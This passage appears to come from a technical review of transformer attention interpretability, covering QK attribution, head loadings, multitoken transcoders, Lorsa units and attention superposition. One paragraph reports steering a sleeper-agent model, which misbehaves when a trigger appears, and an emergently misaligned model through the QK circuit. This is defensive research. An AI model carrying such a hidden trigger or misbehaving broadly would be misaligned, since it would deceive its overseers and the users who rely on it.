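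The three results also fit an account in which both pathways are necessary. Early attention might assemble the subject's name from its separate tokens, and the MLPs might then use the name to retrieve the fact. Restoring attention would help because the MLPs would receive the right name. Severing attention would do little once the restored hidden state contained the name, but severing the MLPs would prevent retrieval. Zeroing early attention would leave the MLPs without a usable name. A large effect from attention therefore doesn't show that attention stores the fact.

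The difference between model families isn't consistent either. Early attention also contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing it caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2 3B. Results were inconsistent for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen. The evidence shows that the balance between attention and features varies between models, but it doesn't show that architecture explains the variation.

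### Gathering a value that the prompt never states

A model sometimes has to work out a value that isn't written in the prompt. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studies how such a value reaches a form that the model can put into words. The prompts contain a passage and a table that pairs languages with symbols. One version asks for the symbol paired with the passage's language, so the model has to identify the language without naming it. A control version asks whether the passage contains a question mark.

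In Qwen3.6-27B, a single probe could identify the language at the end of the prompt regardless of the question. Its accuracy ranged from 57.5% for the control to 80.8% when the question asked for the language directly, compared with 9.0% when Mazaheri shuffled the labels. This might suggest that the value is already in place and that some gate makes it available when the task requires it.

To test this, Mazaheri replaced activations near the end of the prompt with those from a prompt in another language. A readout a few layers later measured how strongly the other language appeared in a form close to the model's vocabulary. Replacing the residual stream at layer 39 of 64 had 25 to 38 times the largest effect of any replacement below a window of middle layers. Replacing only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect of replacing the whole stream, while the MLP output at that layer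 had an effect in the opposite direction. With the control question, the same attention replacement had about a sixteenth of the effect. Mazaheri concludes that the task changes how much of the value is gathered by attention at the final position.

This conclusion depends on the scale the readout uses to measure change. On a percentile scale, which barely distinguishes between words near the top of the ranking, layer 39's advantage shrinks to between 1.1 and 2.7 times and is no longer statistically reliable. Mazaheri's main figures use a scale that distinguishes more finely between those words.

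Replacing the attention output had almost the same effect on the readout as replacing the whole residual stream, but it switched the answer to the symbol for the other language in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 of 80 for the residual stream. Replacing all the attention and MLP outputs from layers 36 to 42 together also had little effect on the answer, so the gathered value isn't enough to determine the answer.

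Mazaheri describes the gathering as necessary, but the evidence that attention specifically is necessary is weaker. When the layer 39 residual stream was replaced with an average, accuracy on direct questions about the language fell from 98% to 38%, while the control was unharmed. However, that stream contains much more than the layer's attention output, and ablating the main attention head had no statistically reliable effect. The detailed results on attention also come mostly from one model, in which only every fourth layer uses standard attention. Results from a second task, tracking objects as they change places, again pointed to attention, but the effect was spread over more layers.

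These experiments don't establish what controls how much information attention gathers. Mazaheri rules out a gate that only reveals a value already at the final position, but not one that acts on the route from the passage. Swapping only the attention patterns between the two questions would help test for the second kind of gate.

### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head after showing that the model needs the head, that its activation encodes the relevant quantity, and that restoring the activation reverses the effect of removing it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) argues that these findings don't show that the head carries a reusable computation. If it did, copying its activation into another prompt should make the model perform that computation there.

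Quirke tested this on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. In one example, removing a set of five heads from Qwen damages its ability to add and subtract clock times much more than its performance on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt tokens repairs 82% of the damage from removing that head, and probes can decode task information from the selected heads.

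Quirke then moved that head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. In the control, an activation from a prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying broad information about the prompt rather than the addition operation. Without the control, a researcher could easily have reported that the head stored the operation.

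Eight representative heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests with repair on the prompt tokens, but all eight failed the transfer test. Five had almost no effect or moved the answer in the wrong direction, and the other three had effects no larger than those of the controls.

The failure to transfer is strong evidence that these heads can't be used to switch the operation in other contexts, but it doesn't undermine the claim that they move information. A head that copies an operand can be essential even though its output doesn't specify whether to add or subtract. Two of the eight heads are in layer 0, where heads read only token embeddings, so it isn't surprising that those two don't carry a finished computation.

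The negative results also have limits. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke did not test whether MLPs carry out the computation instead. To check the method, Quirke inserted a vector known to represent a task into Qwen. This raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested something else. The prompts in the transfer tests also explicitly requested something else, so those tests could have failed partly because such requests are hard to override.

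### What a division of labour would mean

Saying that attention is responsible for 70% of a task and features for 30% makes sense only if their contributions add up. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 logits, and an experimenter removes the relevant attention route, the relevant MLP features, or both:

| How the pathways combine | Loss without attention route | Loss without features | Loss without both |
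|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One feeds the other | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An effect can be divided between attention and features, into shares such as 75% and 25%, only when they contribute separately. If attention supplies the operands and features combine them, each accounts for the whole answer. If either pathway is enough by itself, neither seems to matter when only one is removed. In both cases, the interaction between the pathways is as large as the whole effect. The four-run decomposition measures this interaction for patterns and content.

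Describing what each pathway contributes is more useful than choosing between them. With attention patterns and normalisation fixed, heads are linear, so they can add content from several positions but can't compute something that depends on a particular combination. If arithmetic is split between the pathways, the heads would deliver the operands and the MLPs would calculate the result. Swapping an operand's content on its way to the last token should then make the MLPs calculate a different result, and inserting MLP outputs from another prompt should change the result even when the heads deliver the original operands. If the attention patterns also change with the operands, the softmax may be calculating part of the result, which makes the split less clear.

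Testing one position at a time can miss information that the model uses if that information is spread over many positions. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied how models infer a task from examples. In Llama-3.2 3B, they could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the examples, but replacing the activation at that token with one from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. Replacing the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8 made it switch in 96% of cases for one pair of tasks. That was among the best results. Replacing the activations at the examples' outputs made it switch in an average of 16.7% of cases over all 56 pairs.

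The division can also change between similar prompts. In Li and colleagues' two-symbol experiment, one head accounted for most of the effect when all copies of one symbol came first. When the order was reversed, even twelve heads accounted for only 65.5% of it by the removal test.

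## Can features explain why a head attends where it does?

An attribution graph with frozen attention can show that a head copied "Sally" from an earlier position, but not why the head attended to that position. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to explain this. It splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that might supply it.

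### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Leaving out a scaling constant, a head's score for attending from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$S_{t,s} = x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each residual stream as long as the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the residual stream writes each stream as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error:

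$$x_t = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + e_t, \qquad x_s = \sum_j a'_j d_j + b + e_s$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are activations at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder directions. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{t,s} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}$$

The number in brackets depends only on trained weights. If it is positive, feature $i$ at the query raises the head's attention score for tokens where feature $j$ is active, and if it is negative, the score falls. For models that normalise the residual stream before attention, the calculation also treats the normalisation as a fixed linear map. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which change the query-key map depending on where the two tokens are, so part of the score comes from position and not from any feature.

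Kamath and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of pair push the relevant heads towards the first "Sue". "Mary" features at the query match features for "token after 'Mary'" at the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms are weak. This table has the same pattern, with invented numbers:

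| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" (activation 3) | Key: name of aunt or uncle (activation 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (activation 2) | −0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The 3.0 is the product of the two activations and a weight of 0.5. If the bias and error terms add 0.5, the score is 5.0. If we count only the feature pairs, deleting the "Mary" feature removes 3.2 and deleting "token after 'Mary'" removes 2.7, but deleting both removes only 2.9, because deleting either one already removes the whole 3.0. The method therefore assigns credit to pairs and can't divide it between the two features.

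Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already written attention scores as a sum over feature pairs. They combined SAEs with transcoders in GPT-2 small and studied a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice. At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the earlier "M", and the largest contributions to its score came from a "Web" feature at the query and a "previous token is 'Web'" feature at the key. They traced the feature at the key back to a layer 2 head that copies information from the previous token. Together, these steps describe the two-step induction mechanism in terms of features.

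Ge and colleagues also found differences that head-level analysis had missed. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and also when the sentence begins "When John and Mary". The same heads are involved in both cases, but they use different features. If "Mary" is the second name, the model identifies it through a feature for a name that follows "and". If it is the first, the model uses a feature for the likely main topic of the text. The researchers caution that their analysis is specific to particular inputs and may not generalise.

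If 100 features are active at each position, the sum for one score has 10,000 feature pairs, and a head choosing among 500 positions has 5 million pairs across its scores. Kamath and colleagues list the pairs by size and read the top of the list, which they call "somewhat brute force". This works when a few kinds of pair dominate, but a score made of thousands of small contributions has no short explanation in terms of feature pairs. Even for "Mary Sue", they describe their two-pair account as a dramatic oversimplification.

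Other work has looked for a smaller set of feature pairs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains separate query and key dictionaries to reconstruct the attention pattern, then masks out pairs to leave a smaller set. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the interactions without SAEs, using covariances, which measure how activations vary together.

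### From scores to attention weights

The split is exact for a score but not for the attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. How much a pair affects the weight therefore depends on the other scores as well as on the pair's own contribution. If "Sue" has the score of 5.0 from the example and the only other position has a score of 2.0, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.95. Deleting the "token after 'Mary'" feature lowers the score for "Sue" to 2.3 and its weight to 0.57. If the other position had a score of −3.0 instead, the same deletion would only lower the weight from 0.9997 to 0.995.

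If a query feature adds the same amount to every position's score, that contribution doesn't affect the attention pattern, because the softmax cancels it out. Without position-dependent weights, this applies to every term that combines the query with the constant bias on the key side. The reverse combination, a bias on the query side with a feature on the key side, does affect the pattern. It represents a head's tendency to attend to certain content regardless of the current token. Ge and colleagues found a layer 1 head that attends to square brackets in this way.

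The comparison between two positions does split exactly, since

$$\ln \frac{A_{t,s}}{A_{t,r}} = S_{t,s} - S_{t,r}$$

and both scores are sums over pairs. This makes it possible to explain why a head preferred $s$ to $r$, provided the analyst knows which $r$ to compare with. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits relative attention of this kind using singular vectors, a set of directions computed from a head's own weights. In a toy model with one relevant feature pair in the input, many terms contributed early in training, but only one was significant by the end. Language models have many pairs active at once, so their scores are unlikely to be as tidy.

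Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions at every position, including negative ones that explain why a head did not attend to a token, but they have to look for the important negative ones by hand.

### Which heads carried an edge

Before explaining a head's attention, the analyst needs to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is simple when a single head writes directly into a transcoder feature. For that case, *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses Dunefsky and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the attention weight by what the OV circuit delivers to the feature. Identifying the heads is much harder when the source is a feature several layers earlier, because many chains of heads could connect the two features. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem.

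Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by placing features at every layer, so that an edge never spans more than one attention layer. They tried three ways of doing this:

- replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions
- adding SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer to a transcoder graph
- using SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer

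They chose the last option because the first two accumulated reconstruction error across layers, which left error nodes dominating the graphs. An edge between features in adjacent layers is then the sum of a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. The attention part splits by head:

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A^h_{t,s}$$

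where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the decoder vectors of the source and target features, and $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's output and value matrices. Each term is a head loading, the amount that one head contributes to the edge. An edge of 3.0 might turn out to consist of 2.6 from one head, 0.7 from another and −0.3 from a third.

However, these are no longer transcoder graphs, so the edges through the MLPs are not linear, which removes part of what made transcoders attractive for explaining MLPs. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt at hand.

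Head loadings also don't help much if an edge is spread over many heads. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, report that dozens of attention components typically affect a single edge. To reduce this number, they continue training the model with a penalty on the number of attention connections while holding its prediction loss close to a target. This left 0.22% of connections active in GPT-2, where the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. Circuits in the sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads, and fewer heads carried each edge. But these circuits describe the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

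### Induction

In the frozen-attention graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, head loadings showed that a small set of heads carried the edge from the "Sally" features to the output "Sally". According to the QK attributions, these heads combine two heuristics, one for finding any name and one for finding the names of aunts and uncles specifically.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the QK circuits of those heads. This did not change what the heads would copy from "Sally", so the effect had to start with a change in where they attended. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

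They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensated by attending to "Sally" when they hadn't before. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. This is a rare direct comparison between frozen and recomputed attention. On this prompt, the other heads' recomputed patterns seem to have partly offset the intervention, so freezing them made it look stronger.

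The attributions also explain how "Sally" got an aunt feature. Earlier heads attend from "Sally" to the word before it because "first name" features at the query match "title preceding name" features at the key. These title features fire on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The intervention didn't test this step. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of position, which would matter if a prompt mentioned two aunts and the model had to choose the more recent one.

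### Antonyms

Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The researchers guessed that "opposite heads" were inverting the meaning, but they could neither confirm this nor explain what would trigger such heads.

Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried these edges. Their attention scores depended partly on "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. This is good evidence that the "opposite" features help trigger the heads, but weaker evidence about how "small" becomes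 "large", since any inversion would have to take place in the OV circuit.

### Multiple choice

In the question about the end of the Second World War, the frozen-attention graph didn't show why the model picked option B. QK attribution supports Ameisen and colleagues' conjecture that "correct answer" features steer attention to that option. The heads that carry the edge respond to these features on the key side. Part of the score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads always have some tendency to attend to correct answers. This tendency is stronger when the query has a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question.

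Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, both alone and while adding them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed as they steered, and they consider the mechanism validated. The explanation is incomplete because it leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In the graph, features for 1945 appear to combine with features for the end of the war from the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions. QK attribution can only trace attention back to features, so the rest of the graph is needed to explain where those features came from.

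### Judging whether a statement is correct

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced the "Yes" to a "plausible properties of things" feature and the "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both features received strong inputs from the "banana" token, including from generic noun features, but those inputs did not explain why the two prompts activated different features.

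The "concordance heads" carried the information in the yellow case, while the "discordance heads" carried it in the red case. A yellow feature at the query and a banana feature at the key raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score. A red feature did the reverse. A graph that sums all heads into one edge would hide this difference.

On the yellow prompt, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads, amplifying one red feature and suppressing one yellow feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No" even at moderate steering strengths. Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues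 speculate that a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, while one failed check is enough to reject it.

The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", they compare a feature for numbers that are 5 apart with the second operand. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first calculates 23 and then compares. The evidence for this part comes from attributions and attention patterns, and the researchers did not test it with a separate intervention.

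In this example, attention compares the colour with the fruit as well as passing information to the MLPs. The comparison happens in the attention score, and the heads convert the result into features that later layers can use.

### Does an explanation of one prompt generalise?

All four case studies examine one model on a few prompts that the researchers chose. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that computes QK attributions for any two positions in a text. They used it to follow individual heads in the same model across many examples.

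The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early-layer head attends from the second token to the first. In individual examples, the attributions pair a feature for the three-digit part with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that none of the individual attributions had shown.

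The multiple-choice head raised the opposite problem, because its role was broader than the original prompt suggested. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also acts in sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, where it appears to find content that the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key weights map many of them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they have examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe that function precisely.

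Attributions were most useful for a head whose attention looked senseless. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The top pair of features was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had written the Zambian feature onto "a" after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues already suspected that the head attends between things that don't belong together. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, the head attended from the country's name to the one foreign city more than to any other city. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the original example, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as their hypothesis predicted. But many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the pattern.

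The tool examines one query and one key at a time. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it's present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B, and Luger and colleagues point out that their analysis wouldn't detect this rule.

### Reading attention roles from the weights

Another way around the limits of a single prompt is to use only the trained weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the score between every pair of SAE features in each head of the next layer, as if each feature were alone at its position. They then apply the softmax across the whole dictionary, so every feature competes with all the others for attention. This gives two kinds of attention role:

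- A query specialist gives more than 95% of its attention to its ten favourite key features in at least one head.
- A key hub receives, in at least one head, an average of more than 25% of the attention of the ten query features that attend to it most.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

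These percentages depend on the thresholds and the dictionary. If a feature has to concentrate only half its attention to count as a query specialist, the share in Llama rises to 21.1%. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma-2 9B's, so each feature competes with more others. Only a small fraction of the features are active in an actual prompt, and the keys a specialist attends to most may never appear alongside it.

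To check that the roles are real, Liu and Deng set flagged features to zero on the prompts that activate them most and recomputed the next layer's attention. They compared each one with an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar test on Lorsa units, a sparse replacement for attention heads.)

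For query specialists, they measured the change in the attention pattern using KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. The median ranged from 0.010 to 0.246 across the layers they tested. For scale, a change from an even split between two positions to 62% and 38% gives a divergence of about 0.03. The typical effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of the matched feature, depending on the layer. For key hubs, it was 9 to 37 times that of the matched feature, but the median changes in the attention that later positions paid to the hub were small, at most about 0.003. These changes are averages over 50 to 80 positions in most cases.

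The ratios probably overstate the difference. Each flagged feature was at its peak, on a prompt chosen because it activates that feature strongly, while the matched feature only had to be active. The features were matched on the length of their decoder vectors but not on their activations, so deleting the flagged feature may have removed a much larger vector. The results for key hubs also give only the size of the change, so they don't show that deleting a hub consistently reduces attention to it. Still, the flagged feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of pairs in every test, so the weights probably identify features that influence attention.

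Liu and Deng also compared these roles with how easily a feature can be described by a coherent group of tokens. In both Gemma models, features with a clear token meaning were less likely than others to have high attention scores. The reverse was true in Llama's early layers. An analyst who keeps only features with obvious token labels could therefore discard many that influence attention. But the method measures effects only on the next layer, so it misses features that influence attention in later layers.

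### Steering through the QK circuit

If feature pairs determine where a head attends, changing those pairs should allow more precise control than adding a vector to the whole residual stream. *Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues) splits attention into contributions from individual features and uses this breakdown to steer two kinds of model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

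One was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In TinyStories-33M, which has only 33 million parameters, their method suppressed the triggered behaviour completely. In 20% of cases, the output matched the original text word for word, so the intervention had removed the behaviour without changing anything else.

The other kind showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. Intervening on the QK side gave close to 40% greater control over this behaviour than conventional steering. Manning-Coe and colleagues find this surprising because earlier attention-based interventions had focused on the OV side. Successful steering shows that the QK circuit can control the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it through a different mechanism.

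## Can attention itself be broken into sparse, readable units?

QK attribution explains where a model's own heads attend, but a head may be a poor unit of analysis because it can do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. When it occurs, identifying a head isn't enough to identify a mechanism. Some researchers therefore train sparse replacements for attention, much as transcoders replace MLPs, while others retrain the model to use fewer attention connections.

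### How heads can share jobs

Suppose three heads divide their attention among three earlier words, X, Y and Z:

| Pattern | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 + Head 2 − Head 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No head attends only to X, but adding the first two patterns and subtracting the third gives a pattern that does. The model can subtract because a head's OV circuit can write the same content with the opposite sign. Similar combinations isolate Y and Z. Together, the heads can therefore do three precise jobs, although each looks vague on its own. Deleting any one head would disrupt all three jobs.

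*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* gathers evidence that one attention head can do several jobs, and that one job may be spread across several heads. Heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" also copy words, complete acronyms and compare numbers. In an artificial example, researchers fitted five attention jobs into two heads. One attempt to interpret the heads in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them, but this is weak evidence by itself, since a head may seem meaningless only because the tools for describing it are poor. A stronger test is to build a replacement for attention and see whether it gets worse when each unit can use only one head.

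### Two attempts at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break attention into sparse, readable units in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the work in *Progress on Attention* and ask readers to treat it like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

Their first attempt, the attention replacement layer, has many more heads than the original layer and learns to produce the same output from the same input. To keep each head simple, they add a penalty of the form

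$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it tends to be small when the matrix acts along only a few directions. An example shows why $\beta$ has to lie in this range. If two unrelated rules each have a norm of 1 in both circuits, two separate heads have a total penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while one head that combines them has a penalty of $(2 \times 2)^{\beta}$, which is more than 2 if $\beta$ is above one half. The penalty then favours separate heads for unrelated rules.

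Induction is different because it uses one matching rule to copy many kinds of content. If matching and copying each need four directions, a single head has a penalty of $16^{\beta}$. Four heads that each repeat the matching but copy only one direction have a total penalty of $4 \times 4^{\beta}$. This is larger if $\beta$ is below 1, so the penalty favours keeping induction in one head.

If the layer had worked, each head would have shown both where information moves and what moves. It produced some heads with specific rules and others that seemed to do induction, but the results were messy. The researchers had trouble training large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear measure for comparing versions. They think the approach could probably work but would be difficult.

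Their second attempt, the multitoken transcoder, leaves out the question of why a head attends where it does. It has three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each position and computes feature activations, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature combines the original heads' attention patterns using its own fixed weights, and uses the result to move its activation to later positions.
3. A decoder turns the activations that arrive at each position into the predicted output.

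If $a_{s,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $s$, and $\lambda_{i,h}$ is its weight for head $h$, the amount that arrives at position $t$ is

$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{s \le t}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_{i,h}\,A^h_{t,s}\Big)\,a_{s,i}$$

In the example with three heads, a feature with weights of 1, 1 and −1 would carry only information from X. The transcoder can also imitate an MLP by using a pattern in which each position attends only to itself, so a single feature could both move and transform information.

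Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features rely mainly on known induction heads, and many have almost identical weights.

To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature can use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features as the full version to reach the same accuracy. It was bound to do somewhat worse because it is more restricted. But its features also attended between seemingly unrelated words more often, which the loss of flexibility doesn't explain as well. They consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

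Jobs seem to extend across layers too. Layers 4 and 10 contain the model's clearest induction heads. One SAE trained on the value vectors of both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. A method that replaces one layer at a time may therefore split a single job into several pieces.

They also tried SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. These SAEs are easier to train because they need only one position at a time. Adding them to a cross-layer transcoder graph shows the layer and position where attention acts. This was less useful than they expected because the new features were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from it.

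Neither the multitoken transcoders nor these SAEs explain attention patterns. To explain them, the researchers tried to reconstruct each pattern from pairs of query and key features, in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. With the simplest kind of pair, they struggled to match the patterns using few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. They consider how attention patterns form to be the main remaining problem.

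### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, comes from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University. It replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, which this section calls units to distinguish them from the model's own heads. Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa computes its own attention patterns. At position $t$, the activation of unit $h$ is

$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\,(w^h_v \cdot x_s)$$

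Each Lorsa unit first computes an attention pattern from queries and keys, like an ordinary head. It then takes the dot product of the residual stream at each position with a single direction, $w^h_v$. Its activation is the sum of these dot products, weighted by the attention pattern. Lorsa keeps the $K$ units with the largest activations at each position and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining unit adds its activation times a single output direction.

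An ordinary head in Llama-3.1-8B can move 128 numbers at once, so it can carry many kinds of content. A Lorsa unit moves only one, which makes it easier to say what it carries. Its activation is also easy to trace back to individual words. If a unit reads 5 at "Dallas" with a weight of 0.8, and 1 at another word with a weight of 0.2, its activation is 4.2. "Dallas" contributes 4.0 of that.

Lorsa learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and the original layer's, using text from a pool of 800 million tokens. The researchers trained it on every layer of two models:

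| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has far fewer QK circuits than units. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads, so they kept the full size and had units share circuits to save parameters. Each group of 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, always attends to the same positions, and its members differ only in the information they move. Lorsa therefore breaks up the OV side of attention much more finely than the QK side. The researchers call this a significant limitation because it raises doubts about whether the units can be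 understood independently.

They also tested whether Lorsa needs new attention patterns. It left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when it learned its own QK circuits from a random start, and 12.4% when they gave it the original heads' QK circuits and kept them fixed. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits lack, but the difference is only about one percentage point, so the original patterns are enough for most of the reconstruction.

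The researchers counted how many of Pythia's heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit. About half of the units need only one head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and the rest need more. The main text says that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which would fit only those that need three or more. These counts support attention superposition, but also suggest that a single head is a reasonable starting point for many jobs.

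### What the units do

Many Lorsa units are narrower versions of known attention heads. One induction unit in Pythia handles only the word "you". It attends from words such as "thank" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word, and it makes "you" more likely to come next. Two general induction heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this unit, so it is more specific than either head and combines computation that analyzing the heads separately would divide. Other units do induction for surnames, abbreviations or Italian text.

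A successor unit attends to the previous number in a sequence and predicts the next one. Attention-sink units attend to the marker at the start of the text, as attention heads commonly do.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found units for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. This adds detail to the account in which attention delivers the operands and MLPs calculate the sum. Attention seems to deliver overlapping clues about each number rather than a copy of it.

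In a readability test on Pythia, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each unit from its strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. Lorsa scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no reliable difference. The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a kind of induction unit that works on characters instead of whole tokens.

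Early attempts to find Lorsa units that work together across layers, as the two heads in induction do, failed. Lorsa also handles one layer at a time, so it can't combine a computation spread across several layers into one unit.

### Attention outputs use few dimensions

Most Lorsa units never activate, even after the researchers searched for better training settings, and SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the shape of the data.

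They collected 10 million activation vectors at each point they studied and measured their effective rank. This takes the singular values of the data, which show how much it varies along each direction, scales them into shares $p_k$ that sum to one, and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

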